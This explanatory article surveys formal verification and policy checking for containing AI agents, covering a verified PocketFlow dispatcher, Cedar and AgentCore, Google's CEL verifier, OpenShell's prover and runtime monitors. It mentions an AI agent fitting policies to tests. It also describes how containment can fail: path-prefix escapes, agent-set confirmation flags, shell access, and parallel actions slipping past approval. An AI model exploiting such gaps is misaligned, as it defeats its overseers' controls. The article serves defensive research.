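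- **Safety preservation.** If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching program step obeys the program's own policy. For the program, the policy is that sending *n* lowers `left` by exactly *n* and never below zero. This follows from the abstract policy because the two variables always add up to 100.

By the soundness theorem, if the abstract model obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions and the program refines that model, then every step of the program obeys the program's policy, whatever AI chooses the actions. An "AI" here is any function from the history so far to a next action. If the AI chooses at random, the theorem applies to each possible outcome of those choices.

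The proof is a short induction. For any run of the program, the first condition relates the start states. The second condition supplies an abstract step that matches the program's first step and leaves the resulting states related, so it can be applied again to each later step. This builds a run of the abstract model with exactly the actions that the AI chose. By the first premise, every step of that run obeys the abstract policy, so by safety preservation each matching step of the program is safe too.

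None of this mathematics is new. Computer scientists have long used simulations of this kind, and Moon and Varshney follow the style of IronFleet, a 2015 project that proved distributed systems correct. The hard part is finding the relations and the invariant for a real program. The dispatcher hardly needs a second system, but a framework with queues, histories and retries does. People have to judge whether the policy is the one they want, which is easier when the policy describes a model of a page or two.

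### From Dafny to Python

Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The dispatcher's guard looks like this in Dafny, leaving out the actual sending of money:

```
method Pay(spent: nat, amount: nat) returns (total: nat)
  requires spent <= 100
  ensures total <= 100
{
  if spent + amount <= 100 {
    total := spent + amount;
  } else {
    total := spent;
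  }
}
```

The type `nat` is a non-negative whole number. As *AxDafny* (2026) explains, a `requires` clause states what a method assumes about its inputs, and an `ensures` clause states what it guarantees about its outputs. Dafny turns the method into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, which searches for values that meet the assumptions but break the guarantee. If no such values exist, the method is correct for every input. The faulty guard, `amount <= 100`, allows such values, for example 60 and 60, so Dafny reports an error. For some failed conditions, it can also produce concrete counterexamples.

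Loops need more help from the programmer, who has to supply an invariant. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that Dafny also checks whether this invariant implies the guarantee when the loop ends. If the invariant is too weak, Dafny rejects a correct program, as it did with `left` and `spent` when the invariant was only the constraint.

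Dafny also accepts some statements without proof if the programmer marks them as assumptions or as descriptions of external code. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), which has language models write verified programs, therefore rejects any submission that uses such constructs to avoid a proof. Moon and Varshney need one of these constructs because the AI is external code. They declare a method called `GetActionFromLLM` that has no body and no `ensures` clause, so the proof can rely on nothing about the result except its type. If someone added a clause promising that the AI returns only permitted actions, Dafny would accept it without proof, which would defeat the purpose of the verification.

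Three levels of description connect the policy to the running software: an abstract model, a more detailed state machine, and executable Dafny code. Dafny checks both links between them. The Dafny compiler then translates the executable code into Python, where `GetActionFromLLM` becomes a call to a small piece of connecting code that gets the AI's next action. The verified loop is therefore new Python generated from the Dafny version, not the framework's original code. Moon and Varshney tested this Python on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The theorem is about the state machine, which does not model concurrency, timing or hardware.

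### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney chose PocketFlow, a framework advertised as 100 lines long. A PocketFlow program is a graph whose nodes do pieces of work, such as calling a language model or reading a file. When a node finishes, it returns the name of an action, and the framework follows the edge with that label to the next node. They verified this dispatch loop for an interface with four types of action.

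They proved three invariants:

- Every file the agent reads is inside a configured workspace.
- Every tool it calls is on a list of allowed tools.
- The number of steps never exceeds a set maximum.

None of these rules could be proved by induction on its own. The proof also needed bookkeeping facts, for example that the length of the recorded history agrees with the step counter.

The first rule in the Dafny code is looser than it sounds, because it counts a path as inside the workspace if the path's text starts with the workspace's name. The path `/work/../secrets` starts with `/work` but leads out of it, so the rule can be bypassed unless other code resolves such paths first. Zhou and colleagues handle the same problem in their system of typed agent programs with a run-time check that follows symbolic links and rejects any path that ends up outside the permitted folder.

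Moon and Varshney tried the method in four runs on two agent workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny proved every obligation, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the dispatcher. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens because language models wrote the specifications and proofs.

This is reportedly the first deductive proof of an agent framework, and it shows that the method can work on a real, if tiny, one. We can infer little from it about how much work a large framework would take. Checking the proof takes only a couple of seconds, which is encouraging, but people usually spend most of their effort in a verification project on finding the specification and the invariants.

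### Having a language model write the proof

Moon and Varshney automated that part with a seven-phase pipeline, itself built on PocketFlow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the writing and reasoning.

| Phase | What it does |
|---|---|
| ContainmentSpec | Maps the workflow's graph and lists what the dispatcher must do on each edge |
| InterfaceContract | Describes the typed interface of the nodes |
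| GenerateSpec | Writes the safety property, the models and the relation between them |
| ValidateSpec | Tests the specification in three ways before the final proof attempt |
| Verify | Runs Dafny |
| ClassifyFailure | Decides whether a failed proof is due to an unmet obligation, a missing annotation or an error in the model |
| ProofRepair | Revises the proof file and nothing else, then returns to ValidateSpec |

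A language model that writes both a program's specification and its proof can inadvertently produce a specification that only repeats what the code does. Given the faulty dispatcher, for example, it might turn the test `amount <= 100` into the property "no payment exceeds 100". That property is true of the program and easy to prove, but the total can still go over the limit.

To prevent this, the pipeline hides the implementation from the step that writes the property. That step receives only the interface description and a template for safety properties. The property is locked before a later step receives the code and builds a model of it. Moon and Varshney express this separation in information-theoretic terms, saying that given the interface, the template and the language model's weights, the property carries no further information about the implementation.

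That is true by construction, but the condition on the weights matters because PocketFlow's source code is public, and the barrier cannot remove anything Opus 4.7 remembers of it from training. A company's private framework would be a cleaner test.

ValidateSpec then checks that the Dafny code parses and has consistent types, and tests the specification with two deliberately broken versions. In one, it removes nearly all of the invariant and empties the proofs. In the other, a language model inserts a plausible modelling error. Both versions must fail verification, because a specification that still verifies after such changes is too weak.

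The measured benefit of the barrier was modest. When the template suited the workflow, removing the barrier changed only small details of the specification, such as adding a condition on the history, and never reduced it to a restatement of the code. Runs without the barrier used 25–56% more tokens because the property-writing step had to read the source. When the template did not suit the workflow, the difference was larger. Without the barrier, one rule was true but empty, and the tests in ValidateSpec missed it. Two workflows are too few to show how often either outcome would occur.

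### Whether a more capable AI weakens the guarantee

Moon and Varshney's main argument for their approach is that other safety methods depend on the AI's behaviour and become less reliable as AIs become more capable, while theirs does not. They say in a seminar announcement that their proof covers any AI, even a superintelligent or hostile one, but both there and in their conference abstract they limit this guarantee to the modelled action boundary.

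The claim is correct about the theorem, which covers every sequence of actions. A more capable AI can only pick a different sequence from the same set, so no choice of amounts will make the correct dispatcher send 101 dollars.

For a real system, the guarantee also depends on everything in the trusted base, including the written policy, the parser and effect exclusivity. Moon and Varshney answer that these are properties of ordinary code, such as whether the parser has a hole, and that they don't change when someone installs a better AI.

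The people who run the system will not know for certain that it has no holes. A weak AI might never find a flaw that a strong one finds in minutes, so the chance of an accident still rises with capability, even though the theorem stays the same. The approach has an advantage over methods that depend on the AI's motives, because engineers can inspect and repair the remaining code, which nobody can yet do for a neural network's intentions.

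More capable AIs can also do more with permitted actions. The dispatcher lets an AI send 100 dollars to anyone, and a capable AI might find a far more harmful use for the money than a weak one. Moon and Varshney exclude deception, manipulation and untruthfulness from their guarantee because no rule about typed actions and states can express them.

The pipeline also brings back some dependence on an AI. Moon and Varshney do not need to trust the AI that runs inside the framework, but a language model wrote the abstract policy and the relation between the two models, and that relation is part of the trusted base. Dafny can check a proof no matter who wrote it, but it can't check whether the policy is what people wanted. Someone has to read the specification, or the guarantee depends on the good behaviour of the AI that wrote it.

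For these reasons, Moon and Varshney's ranking of safety methods seems somewhat misleading. It places containment verification alone at the top because verification covers all possible actions, while red teaming covers only the situations tested. But the ranking doesn't account for what each method checks. A proof that an agent takes at most 20 steps is not stronger evidence of safety than careful tests of whether it lies to its users. Moon and Varshney themselves recommend using both methods, along with a sandbox.

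### Narrow actions and general shells

The value of the proof depends heavily on the list of actions. Suppose the developer adds a `shell(command)` action to the payment dispatcher, where `command` can be any string. The proof about `pay` still holds, since `pay` has not changed, but the AI can now write a command that contacts the bank directly.

To cover the new action, the policy would have to state which strings are harmless. That would take a mathematical description of the shell and of every program on the machine, some of which can run other programs. Without such a description, the verifier can prove only that the AI ran some command. Moon and Varshney accept that a general shell reduces the guarantee to whatever the shell itself guarantees, which is next to nothing. If the AI is instead limited to a short list of specific actions, it has no way to request most harmful acts.

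Restricting what an agent can do makes it less useful, as Zhou and colleagues illustrate with an agent that compiles bibliographies. Every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. If the agent can run arbitrary code, it can easily sort and filter the entries, but it can also write an invented one straight to the file. The developer can prevent this by offering only a single tool that fetches an entry and writes it in one step. But then the agent can't use code to process the entries, so the language model has to read them one by one to find the earliest paper.

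Zhou and colleagues' own solution still lets the AI write programs but uses types to restrict what they can do. The function that writes to the file accepts only entries of type `Trusted`, and only the function that fetches from DBLP can create one. They also proved the general principle. If a language guarantees some property for every program that passes its type checker, and everything the AI writes has to pass, then the property holds for the whole agent, including the developer's own code. This guarantee also holds for any AI, and it shows that a rich set of actions need not be as dangerous as a shell. But the entire agent must be written in a language such as Haskell, which few developers use for this purpose.

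Containment verification therefore suits some agents much better than others. A customer-service agent with a dozen well-defined tools is a good candidate, but coding agents are poor ones because they do most of their work through a shell. Mini-SWE-Agent, for example, passes each action directly to the operating system, so there would be almost nothing to prove.

### Larger frameworks

Moon and Varshney's proof does not cover LangChain, a popular framework, or interfaces with dozens of action types, which they left to future work. Each new action type adds cases to the proof. No one appears to have published a comparable proof of a large production framework since.

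The nearest attempt concerns the Claude Agent SDK. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the SDK's code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a formal verification company, welcome this as a way to find bugs but say it does not show that the code is correct. Opus 5.5 wrote its own interpretation of the program in Lean, and if it left out an error path, every proof about the Lean version would still succeed. A refinement proof would need a justified link between the Lean version and the code, such as a mechanical translation based on the programming language's exact meaning.

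Larger frameworks also run several operations at once, which PocketFlow's proof does not cover. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether six widely used frameworks, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft's Agent Framework, stop when told to. None did so in every case. Five of the six can pause for human approval before an action, but in all five the pause held up only one branch of the agent's work while an action in a parallel branch went ahead. A person could therefore click "reject" after an email had already been sent. When Khan had language models drive unmodified frameworks on tasks that could trigger this fault, it occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not appear on a more natural customer-service benchmark, where the models made their changes one at a time.

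The payment dispatcher has the same weakness. If two calls for 60 dollars arrive together, both may reach the guard while `spent` is still 0, and both will pass. The one-line proof assumes that nothing else runs between the test and the update. The programmer must ensure this, usually with a lock that admits one call at a time.

Khan built a small separate program, SoundGate, instead of trying to repair the frameworks or prove them correct. Every outside action must pass through SoundGate, which makes its decisions one at a time. He proved that a model of its decision logic never releases a rejected action, never releases the same action twice, and holds back anything that still needs approval. Checking the model exposed a defect that testing had missed, in which a late rejection could mark an action as rejected after the gate had released it. Khan tested the running program extensively against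 the model but does not claim to have proved that the program refines it.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) comes closer to a proof of running code. It addresses agents that share data, where one may act on a value that another has just changed. Its refinement proofs connect the runtime's Rust code to abstract state machines. The runtime executes the verified code itself for two procedures, including the check on whether an agent's changes may take effect.

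*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) may describe the most complete example of a verified component in use. Its core is a compiled and deployed Lean program that checks every tool call before the tool runs. Developers can give each permission a quota, such as allowing the agent to send a report to Alice once. The core deducts from the quota before it allows the call, and doesn't restore the quota if the tool fails. The payment dispatcher likewise raises `spent` before it sends the money, because if it sent the money first and crashed before updating the total, it would later allow too much spending. This means a failed payment still counts against the limit.

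Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues proved that no finite quota is exceeded, assuming that calls arrive one at a time, which a lock in the Python code enforces. An Agenra quota counts uses, not dollars, but a developer could cap total payments at $100 by allowing five payments of at most $20 each. The Python code that translates policies, carries messages to the core and calls the tool remains unproved, so it belongs to the trusted base.

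Agenra's core also differs from Moon and Varshney's dispatcher in having no built-in policy. It enforces whatever rules the developer installs, so changing the rules requires no new proof about the program. The developer still has to check whether the new rules allow something they shouldn't. In one Agenra test, raising the quota for sending a report kept every existing workflow intact but allowed the agent to send the report twice.

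## The case for proving the policy instead of the program

Raising a quota in Agenra changes what the agent may do without changing a line of the verified program, so the proof about the program can't detect a mistake in the new quota. Some engineers prefer to prove properties of the rules themselves. A company probably revises its refund rules far more often than the gateway that enforces them, and any revision could accidentally permit something it shouldn't. These engineers think developers should write the rules in a small policy language, limited enough that a tool can automatically answer questions about any policy.

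According to *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), programmers who write the rules in general code easily drop a `not` or nest two conditions wrongly, and such mistakes account for four of the top 25 software weaknesses of 2023. An auditor has to read the application to find out who can do what, and every change to the rules is a change to the program. With a policy language, the rules sit in a separate file, and the application makes one call to a policy engine.

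Cedar is a policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed and released as open source. Google and NVIDIA have also built tools that check policies for AI agents. All three companies are describing their own products. Cedar's developers have also published detailed papers, but there is little other information about Google's and NVIDIA's tools.

### Policies as formulas

A policy is a function that takes a request and returns allow or deny. *AutoCedar* (2026), which uses a language model to write Cedar policies, describes a request by who is asking, the action, the resource it affects, and a context that holds any other facts. For an agent, the action is usually a tool call, and the context includes the call's arguments.

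Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a policy permits anything the old one refused. That question becomes a formula:

∃*x*: new(*x*) ∧ ¬old(*x*)

An SMT solver looks for a request *x* that makes the formula true. If it finds that none exists, the new version permits nothing extra. Otherwise it returns a concrete request that the developer can read and test.

The guards of the two payment dispatchers can be treated as policies, with `spent` as part of the context. If the old rule is `spent + amount <= 100` and the new one is `amount <= 100`, a solver searching for a request that only the new rule permits might return `spent = 60` and `amount = 60`. A request that only the old rule permits would need both `spent + amount <= 100` and `amount > 100`, which is impossible if `spent` is at least 0. The new rule is therefore strictly more permissive, and the developer didn't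 have to supply an invariant or think of a test to find that out.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives a similar example for CEL (Common Expression Language), a small language for conditions in access rules and cloud configuration. A rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production:

```
(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
```

An AI agent tidies it up but leaves out the grouping parentheses:

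```
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

Since `&&` takes precedence over `||`, the shorter rule means "port 80 in production, or port 443 anywhere". Tests that cover only production would all pass. The verifier checks whether the two rules can ever differ and returns port 443 with `is_prod` false as a counterexample. When the shorter rule has parentheses around the two port comparisons, the verifier reports that the rules are equivalent.

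An SMT solver can find such an answer using two components. The first treats `is_prod`, `port == 80` and `port == 443` as three independent statements, each true or false. It might first try making `is_prod` false and the other two true, which makes the rules disagree. The second component checks the arithmetic and rejects this combination, because a port cannot be both 80 and 443. The solver records the conflict so that it never tries that combination again, then tries the case where only `port == 443` is true. This case is consistent, and the second component supplies the value 443. If every combination that made the rules disagree led to a conflict, the solver would have proved the rules equivalent.

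The same method can check a rule against a general requirement. In another of Google's examples, a developer wants every workload to have approval before it enters production, unless an administrator submits it. But the policy's first condition admits any privileged workload before checking for approval. The developer states the requirement as an assumption (no approval, not an administrator) and an assertion (the result is "refuse"), and the verifier returns a privileged workload that the policy admits. Google's main argument for the tool is that AI agents now write policies too, and an agent may fit its policy to the existing tests and fail on everything else.

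### Why the language has no loops

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that answers such questions for every program, but a policy language avoids this limit by excluding loops and unrestricted recursion. Each policy is then one finite expression, and a translator can replace each operator in it with a logical counterpart. The resulting formula describes the policy exactly, including relations such as the one between `spent` and `amount` that interval analysis lost. Loops can't in general be translated this way, because the number of times they will run isn't known in advance.

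Cedar has comparisons, simple arithmetic, if-then-else and tests of group membership, but no general loops or side effects. Cutler and colleagues designed it so that the translation is sound (a result of "impossible" is always right), complete (every counterexample is real) and decidable (the solver can always reach an answer in principle). Cedar's analyser therefore avoids the false alarms that a sound analyser for general programs must sometimes raise.

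Groups were the hard part. A user can belong to a team inside a larger team, and a policy can test whether one team is inside another. For example, no real hierarchy satisfies the condition "team A is inside team B, and team B is inside team A", but a solver without rules for hierarchies may produce one with a cycle and report a false alarm. A rule that no team is ever inside itself would prevent this, but it is a statement about all teams, and statements of that kind made the problem undecidable. Cutler and colleagues noticed that a policy refers to only a finite list of entities, here A and B. Their translator states the rules of hierarchies only for those entities, and they proved that this is enough.

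Even decidable problems can take exponential time in the worst case, but the solver was fast on three example applications. Checking whether a rewritten set of policies was equivalent to the original took 75.1 milliseconds on average, including the translation.

The drawback is that developers can't write every rule they might want. Cedar has only basic string matching and limited ways of searching through data. Rego, a popular policy language with recursive rules, is more expressive, but Cutler and colleagues point out that policy equivalence is undecidable for its family of languages. *LEANGUARD* has people write agent policies in Lean itself, which is more expressive still. On a customer-service benchmark, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and none got through the guard. But no procedure can compare every pair of policies in a language this expressive,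 so a developer who changes a policy may need a new proof.

Google's verifier falls in between. CEL policies can call custom functions, and the verifier returns "Inconclusive" when a possible violation depends on a function it has no description of. It also examines nested data only to a depth the user sets, so a successful check presumably doesn't cover structures nested more deeply.

### Cedar's engine and its Lean model

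A Cedar policy either permits or forbids the requests that match it. The correct payment guard might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when {
  context.amount >= 0 &&
  context.spent + context.amount <= 100
};
```

The engine allows a request if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does. If nothing matches, it refuses.

The engine is itself a Rust program, and a bug in it could make a correct policy worthless. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe in *How We Built Cedar* how they check it. They first wrote a simple version of the main components in Lean. This version has 1,673 lines, while the Rust code has 15,693, including a parser that has no Lean counterpart. They then proved properties of the Lean version, such as that a matching forbid policy always wins and that the order of the policies never affects the decision.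 The longest proof is about the validator, which checks policies for errors before use. It shows that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number.

The proofs took 5,714 lines and exposed four bugs in the validator. One of the bugs could make the validator run forever on certain inputs, and random testing had missed it because it was very unlikely to generate such an input.

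The team uses differential testing to check that the Rust code behaves like the Lean version. A generator produces a random policy, a request and some data, and both versions process them. If the results differ, one of the versions has a bug. The tests run for six hours a day on each component, and most components receive millions of inputs. For parts with no Lean version, the team tests general properties, such as whether printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. By early 2024 the two kinds of test had found 21 bugs. In one case, the Rust code accepted a form of internet address that the Lean version rejected. The team traced the problem to an outside package, which it replaced. In another case, the two versions measured the length of a text differently, and the team dropped the feature after deciding that it would confuse users.

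The quality of such testing depends on the generator. At one point, 35.5% of the conditions it produced were just `true` or `false`, which test almost none of the engine. A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

Disselkoen and colleagues considered stronger guarantees. They could have compiled and deployed the Lean code, but few programmers know Lean, and the compiled C code would be hard to debug. They could also have tried to prove the Rust code correct, but judged the available tools not ready. The tests have missed several bugs. One worrying bug was in the Rust engine's implementation of `in`, the operator that tests group membership, and the generator never produced an input that exposed it. The developers have fixed it, but until then any proof about a policy that used `in` could have been wrong about the running system.

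### Cedar Analysis and AgentCore

Cedar Analysis compares a new set of policies with the old one and reports whether it is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, meaning that each set allows something the other refuses. It translates the policies into logic, and a separate solver, CVC5, produces the answers. In 2024 Cutler and colleagues had proved the translation correct on paper and were still working on a Lean proof. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports that the Lean proof is finished. That proof covers only the translation, so CVC5 remains in the trusted base.

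AWS gives the example of a photo-sharing site where users can view their own photos and any public photo. A developer splits the single policy into three, the last of which forbids access to private photos. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos.

Errors can also make two policies differ. Cedar ignores a policy if evaluating it causes an error, and addition causes an error if the sum doesn't fit in 64 bits. This is harmless under the payment policy above, because an ignored permit policy allows nothing. But a developer could instead permit all payments and add a second policy that forbids any with `context.spent + context.amount > 100`. With 60 dollars spent, a request for the largest 64-bit amount makes the sum overflow, so the engine ignores the forbid policy and allows the payment. Few people would think to test this,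 but Cutler and colleagues' translation models these errors, so comparing the two versions should reveal it.

AWS uses Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that refuses every call unless a policy permits it. For each request, the gateway uses the Cedar engine to check whether the policies allow that tool with those arguments. When the gateway gives the agent a list of tools, it leaves out any that the current policies would always refuse.

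When a developer attaches policies to a gateway, Cedar Analysis checks the whole set and rejects it if it finds certain logical errors. For example, a refund policy can never apply if its author wrote "and" instead of "or" and so required a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum. The comparison tool also helps with changes that look stricter than they are. In AWS's example, a discount applies unless the order contains limited-edition products. The developer adds a condition that limits this exception to orders of more than 200 items, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

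### OpenShell's policy prover

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes and controls which programs, files and network addresses they can use. An agent on a long task may ask for new permissions many times. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) says that permission review breaks down at that scale and presents the policy prover as an answer. The approach follows earlier work at AWS, which used solvers to check access policies for its cloud services.

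OpenShell's *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike*, a design experiment for the prover, describes a network action with six variables: the program making the request, the host, the port, the network layer, the method (such as GET for reading or POST for sending) and the path. A permission is a condition on these variables. For example, permission for the GitHub command-line tool to send data to NVIDIA's repositories fixes the program, host, port and method, and requires the path to start with `/repos/NVIDIA/`.

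Security staff approve a maximum policy once. When the agent or a developer proposes a new policy, the prover runs a containment query to check whether the proposal allows any action that the maximum does not. The query uses the same formula as the comparison of old and new versions, with the maximum in place of the old version. If such an action exists, the solver, Z3, supplies an example. In a sample message in OpenShell's issue tracker, the example is that `/usr/bin/gh` could POST to an administration path, which the maximum does not allow.

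A candidate can stay within the maximum and still be much broader than the agent needs. The same issue proposes a "narrowness budget" to address this. If the sandbox blocked one request about a repository's issues and the agent then asked for access to every NVIDIA repository, the tool would suggest a path that covers only that repository's issues.

Watson (2026), in *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)*, also cut an early version of the prover down to two yes-or-no questions: whether data can leave the sandbox, and whether the agent can write somewhere despite a policy meant to be read-only. He removed four advisory checks and three kinds of output. By September he described the questions an expert might add as "just more formulas", since the encoding of the policy stays the same.

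The six variables leave out what a request contains. If an agent may post comments on a public issue, the prover can confirm that it posts nowhere else, but the comment itself could contain a password.

In November NVIDIA announced that OpenShell would adopt Cedar. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives these reasons: policy comparison is decidable, Cedar is an open industry standard, and it offers a path to policies about time.

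### From written instructions to policies

Most organisations write their rules in ordinary prose, and few of their staff write Cedar. AgentCore lets an administrator describe a rule in English, which a language model translates into Cedar. Cedar's tools then check that the result refers to real tools and parameters and doesn't permit everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions. AWS says this feedback significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures. The checks would catch the confusion of "and" with "or" in the refund policy, but not a limit of 1,000 dollars where the administrator had said 100, because a policy with the wrong limit is still consistent.

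In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tested a similar method on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with electronic medical records. All three work at Sondera, which makes the software that enforces their policies. They started from a synthetic safety policy of 88 rules in English. Hong and colleagues had written the policy for an earlier experiment and coded 23 of its rules by hand.

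In Mondl and colleagues' pipeline, Gemini 3 Pro wrote Cedar policies from the rules, the agent's instructions and its tool descriptions. Cedar's tools checked the syntax and looked for contradictions and empty rules, and Gemini had up to three attempts to fix any errors. A second language model then judged whether the policies matched the English. The English policy lacked some restrictions that were in the code of Hong and colleagues' tool server, so Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe those restrictions to make the comparison with the earlier experiment fair.

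They then replayed recorded runs through the Cedar engine. The table includes only runs in which the agent tried to change a record, since in the others it mostly just looked things up.

| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs with an attempted change | Blocked by Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw web requests | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools with the 23 hand-coded rules | 86 | 85 |
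| Adversarial | Raw web requests | 34 | 34 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools | 33 | 33 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools with the 23 hand-coded rules | 32 | 32 |

The policies blocked all 99 adversarial runs, but they also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary ones. Mondl and colleagues take the high figures as evidence that their policies cover more of the 88 rules than the hand-coded version does. They may be right, though a single rule forbidding every change would have scored even higher. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient and get confirmation before making a change. A live agent might have asked for confirmation after the first refusal and then continued, but a recorded agent can't react. The experiment therefore measures how much the policies forbid, as Mondl and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't show whether an agent could still do its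 job under them. They warn that overly strict policies lead developers to switch the protection off.

*AutoCedar* makes the target more explicit by encoding requirements as Cedar policies that are fixed before the language model starts writing. The solver can then check that the new policy permits nothing beyond an upper limit. If the check fails, the solver returns a request that shows the language model what to correct. Someone still has to get the requirements right, which is a general problem with translating intentions into formal language.

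### Rules about sequences of requests

Cedar is stateless, so each decision depends only on the current request and the data that comes with it. Mondl and colleagues consider this a limitation for agents, whose rules often concern the order of events, such as checking for allergies before prescribing a drug.

The usual workaround is for the gateway to store the history and pass a summary with each request. In the payment example, `spent` is that summary. The solver can prove that the policy never allows a payment when `spent + amount` is over 100. But proving that total payments stay within 100 dollars also requires proving that the gateway adds every approved amount to `spent` before it considers the next call. If the gateway skips this update, or handles two calls at once, the agent can overspend even though the policy is provably correct. So for rules about totals, proving the policy replaces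 only part of the proof about the program.

The summary also means that developers still have to do a little of the work with invariants. The solver checks every possible value of `spent`, including negative values, which would allow payments over 100. A correct gateway never produces negative values, so a developer can exclude them by assuming that `spent` is at least 0, but a policy tool can't check that the gateway keeps it there.

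This works well when one or two numbers or flags describe the history, but becomes awkward when rules refer to many earlier steps. *Sapien* (2026) instead uses a policy language whose rules directly describe the permitted sequences of tool calls.

### The gateway around the policy

A proof about a policy also does not show that the gateway enforces it. Moon and Varshney avoid this gap by proving that the mediating program itself enforces the policy for every action the AI can choose. Cedar relies on its engine to apply the policy correctly, and its developers have tested that engine very thoroughly but not proved it correct. OpenShell has had a wider gap. Its sandbox's run-time rules were written in Rego, while the prover used a separate encoding in Rust and Z3, so a difference between the two could have made a correct proof misleading.

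Supporters can reply that thousands of organisations can share one Cedar engine, so a bug that any of them finds gets fixed for all, and it makes sense to spend years testing it. Their policies all differ and change constantly, so a quick automatic check helps most there. This division of labour seems right to me, but it only covers the decision to allow or deny an action. AWS states that AgentCore's policies apply to tool traffic routed through the gateway, so they depend on effect exclusivity as much as a proof about the program does.

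The gateway also has to supply true facts. In AgentCore, a customer's tier comes from an identity token that the AI cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the AI's own tool call. A rule that limits the quantity is safe, because the tool receives the same number that the engine checked. But a policy might permit a refund only when the call includes `customerConfirmed = true`. The solver can prove that no refund goes through without that value, but the AI can set it without asking the customer.

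## The case for checking actions as they run

A policy can give the wrong result if it relies on a value that the AI sets itself or on the text of a shell command. The command `python report.py` names a script but doesn't show which files the script will open or which addresses it will contact. Even an explicit command to upload a file can become harmful if the file's contents change between runs.

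Some researchers conclude that the system should observe a command's actions as they happen and decide whether to allow them, rather than try to predict what the command will do. The proof then covers only the component that decides.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before it breaks one. Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems work this way. The guard in the payment dispatcher is also a monitor, and the only state it needs to keep is the number `spent`.

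Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, the rules whose every violation shows up in a finite run. The reason is that the monitor can't see the program's future steps or the other runs that might have happened. This limits it in three ways:

- It has to judge each run by itself, since it sees only one.
- It can't allow a violation in the hope that a later step will put things right, because the program might stop first.
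- If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

Together, these conditions define a safety property. Suppose a rule requires a log entry after every payment. When the program attempts a payment, the monitor can't determine whether the entry will follow. If it allows the payment and the program crashes before writing the entry, the run has broken the rule. The monitor can prevent this only by refusing every payment, which enforces a much stricter rule than intended.

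Rules about information flow cause a different problem. Suppose an agent reads a patient's diagnosis and then emails the patient's employer, "See you on Monday." Whether the email leaks anything depends on what the agent would have written if the diagnosis had been different, and no single run can show that. A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example is a monitor with two states that forbids sending any message after reading any file. This rule also blocks many harmless messages, so later designs use rules meant to prevent leaks while blocking less.

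A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, it can't guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because stopping the program doesn't stop time from passing.

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf, as well as stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that such monitors can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. In the payment example, the monitor could hold back the payment until the program wrote the log entry, then release both.

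### Running a command in a disposable layer

*Tether*, by Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, describes a system that holds back the effects of an agent's shell commands to see what each command does before its effects become permanent. Even with this ability, the system enforces only safety properties.

Tether runs each command in a temporary layer on top of the real file system, where the command can read the real files but its changes go into a scratch directory. A tracing program records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request until everything the command has done so far has passed the policy check. When the command finishes, Tether commits the file changes if the policy allows them and discards them otherwise.

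A command can make thousands of system calls, so a component called Isolate translates them into a short list of abstract actions. There are 11 types:

- Six concern files: read, write, create, delete, copy and concatenate.
- Four concern the network, and they distinguish data that passes through the agent's context from data that moves directly to or from a file.
- One is gaining administrator rights.

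System calls don't show exactly which data went where. If a script reads `a.txt` and later writes `b.txt`, Isolate treats `b.txt` as possibly containing data from `a.txt`, even if the script wrote only today's date. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing a flow between files that Isolate tracks.

### Labels that follow the data

Tether gives every file and network address a security label. The labels form a lattice, which is an ordered set in which any two labels have a join (⊔), the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The confidentiality labels are Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, so the join of two of them is simply the higher one. A second scale, Trusted < Untrusted, records whether the data comes from a reliable source. A full label combines both scales, so that

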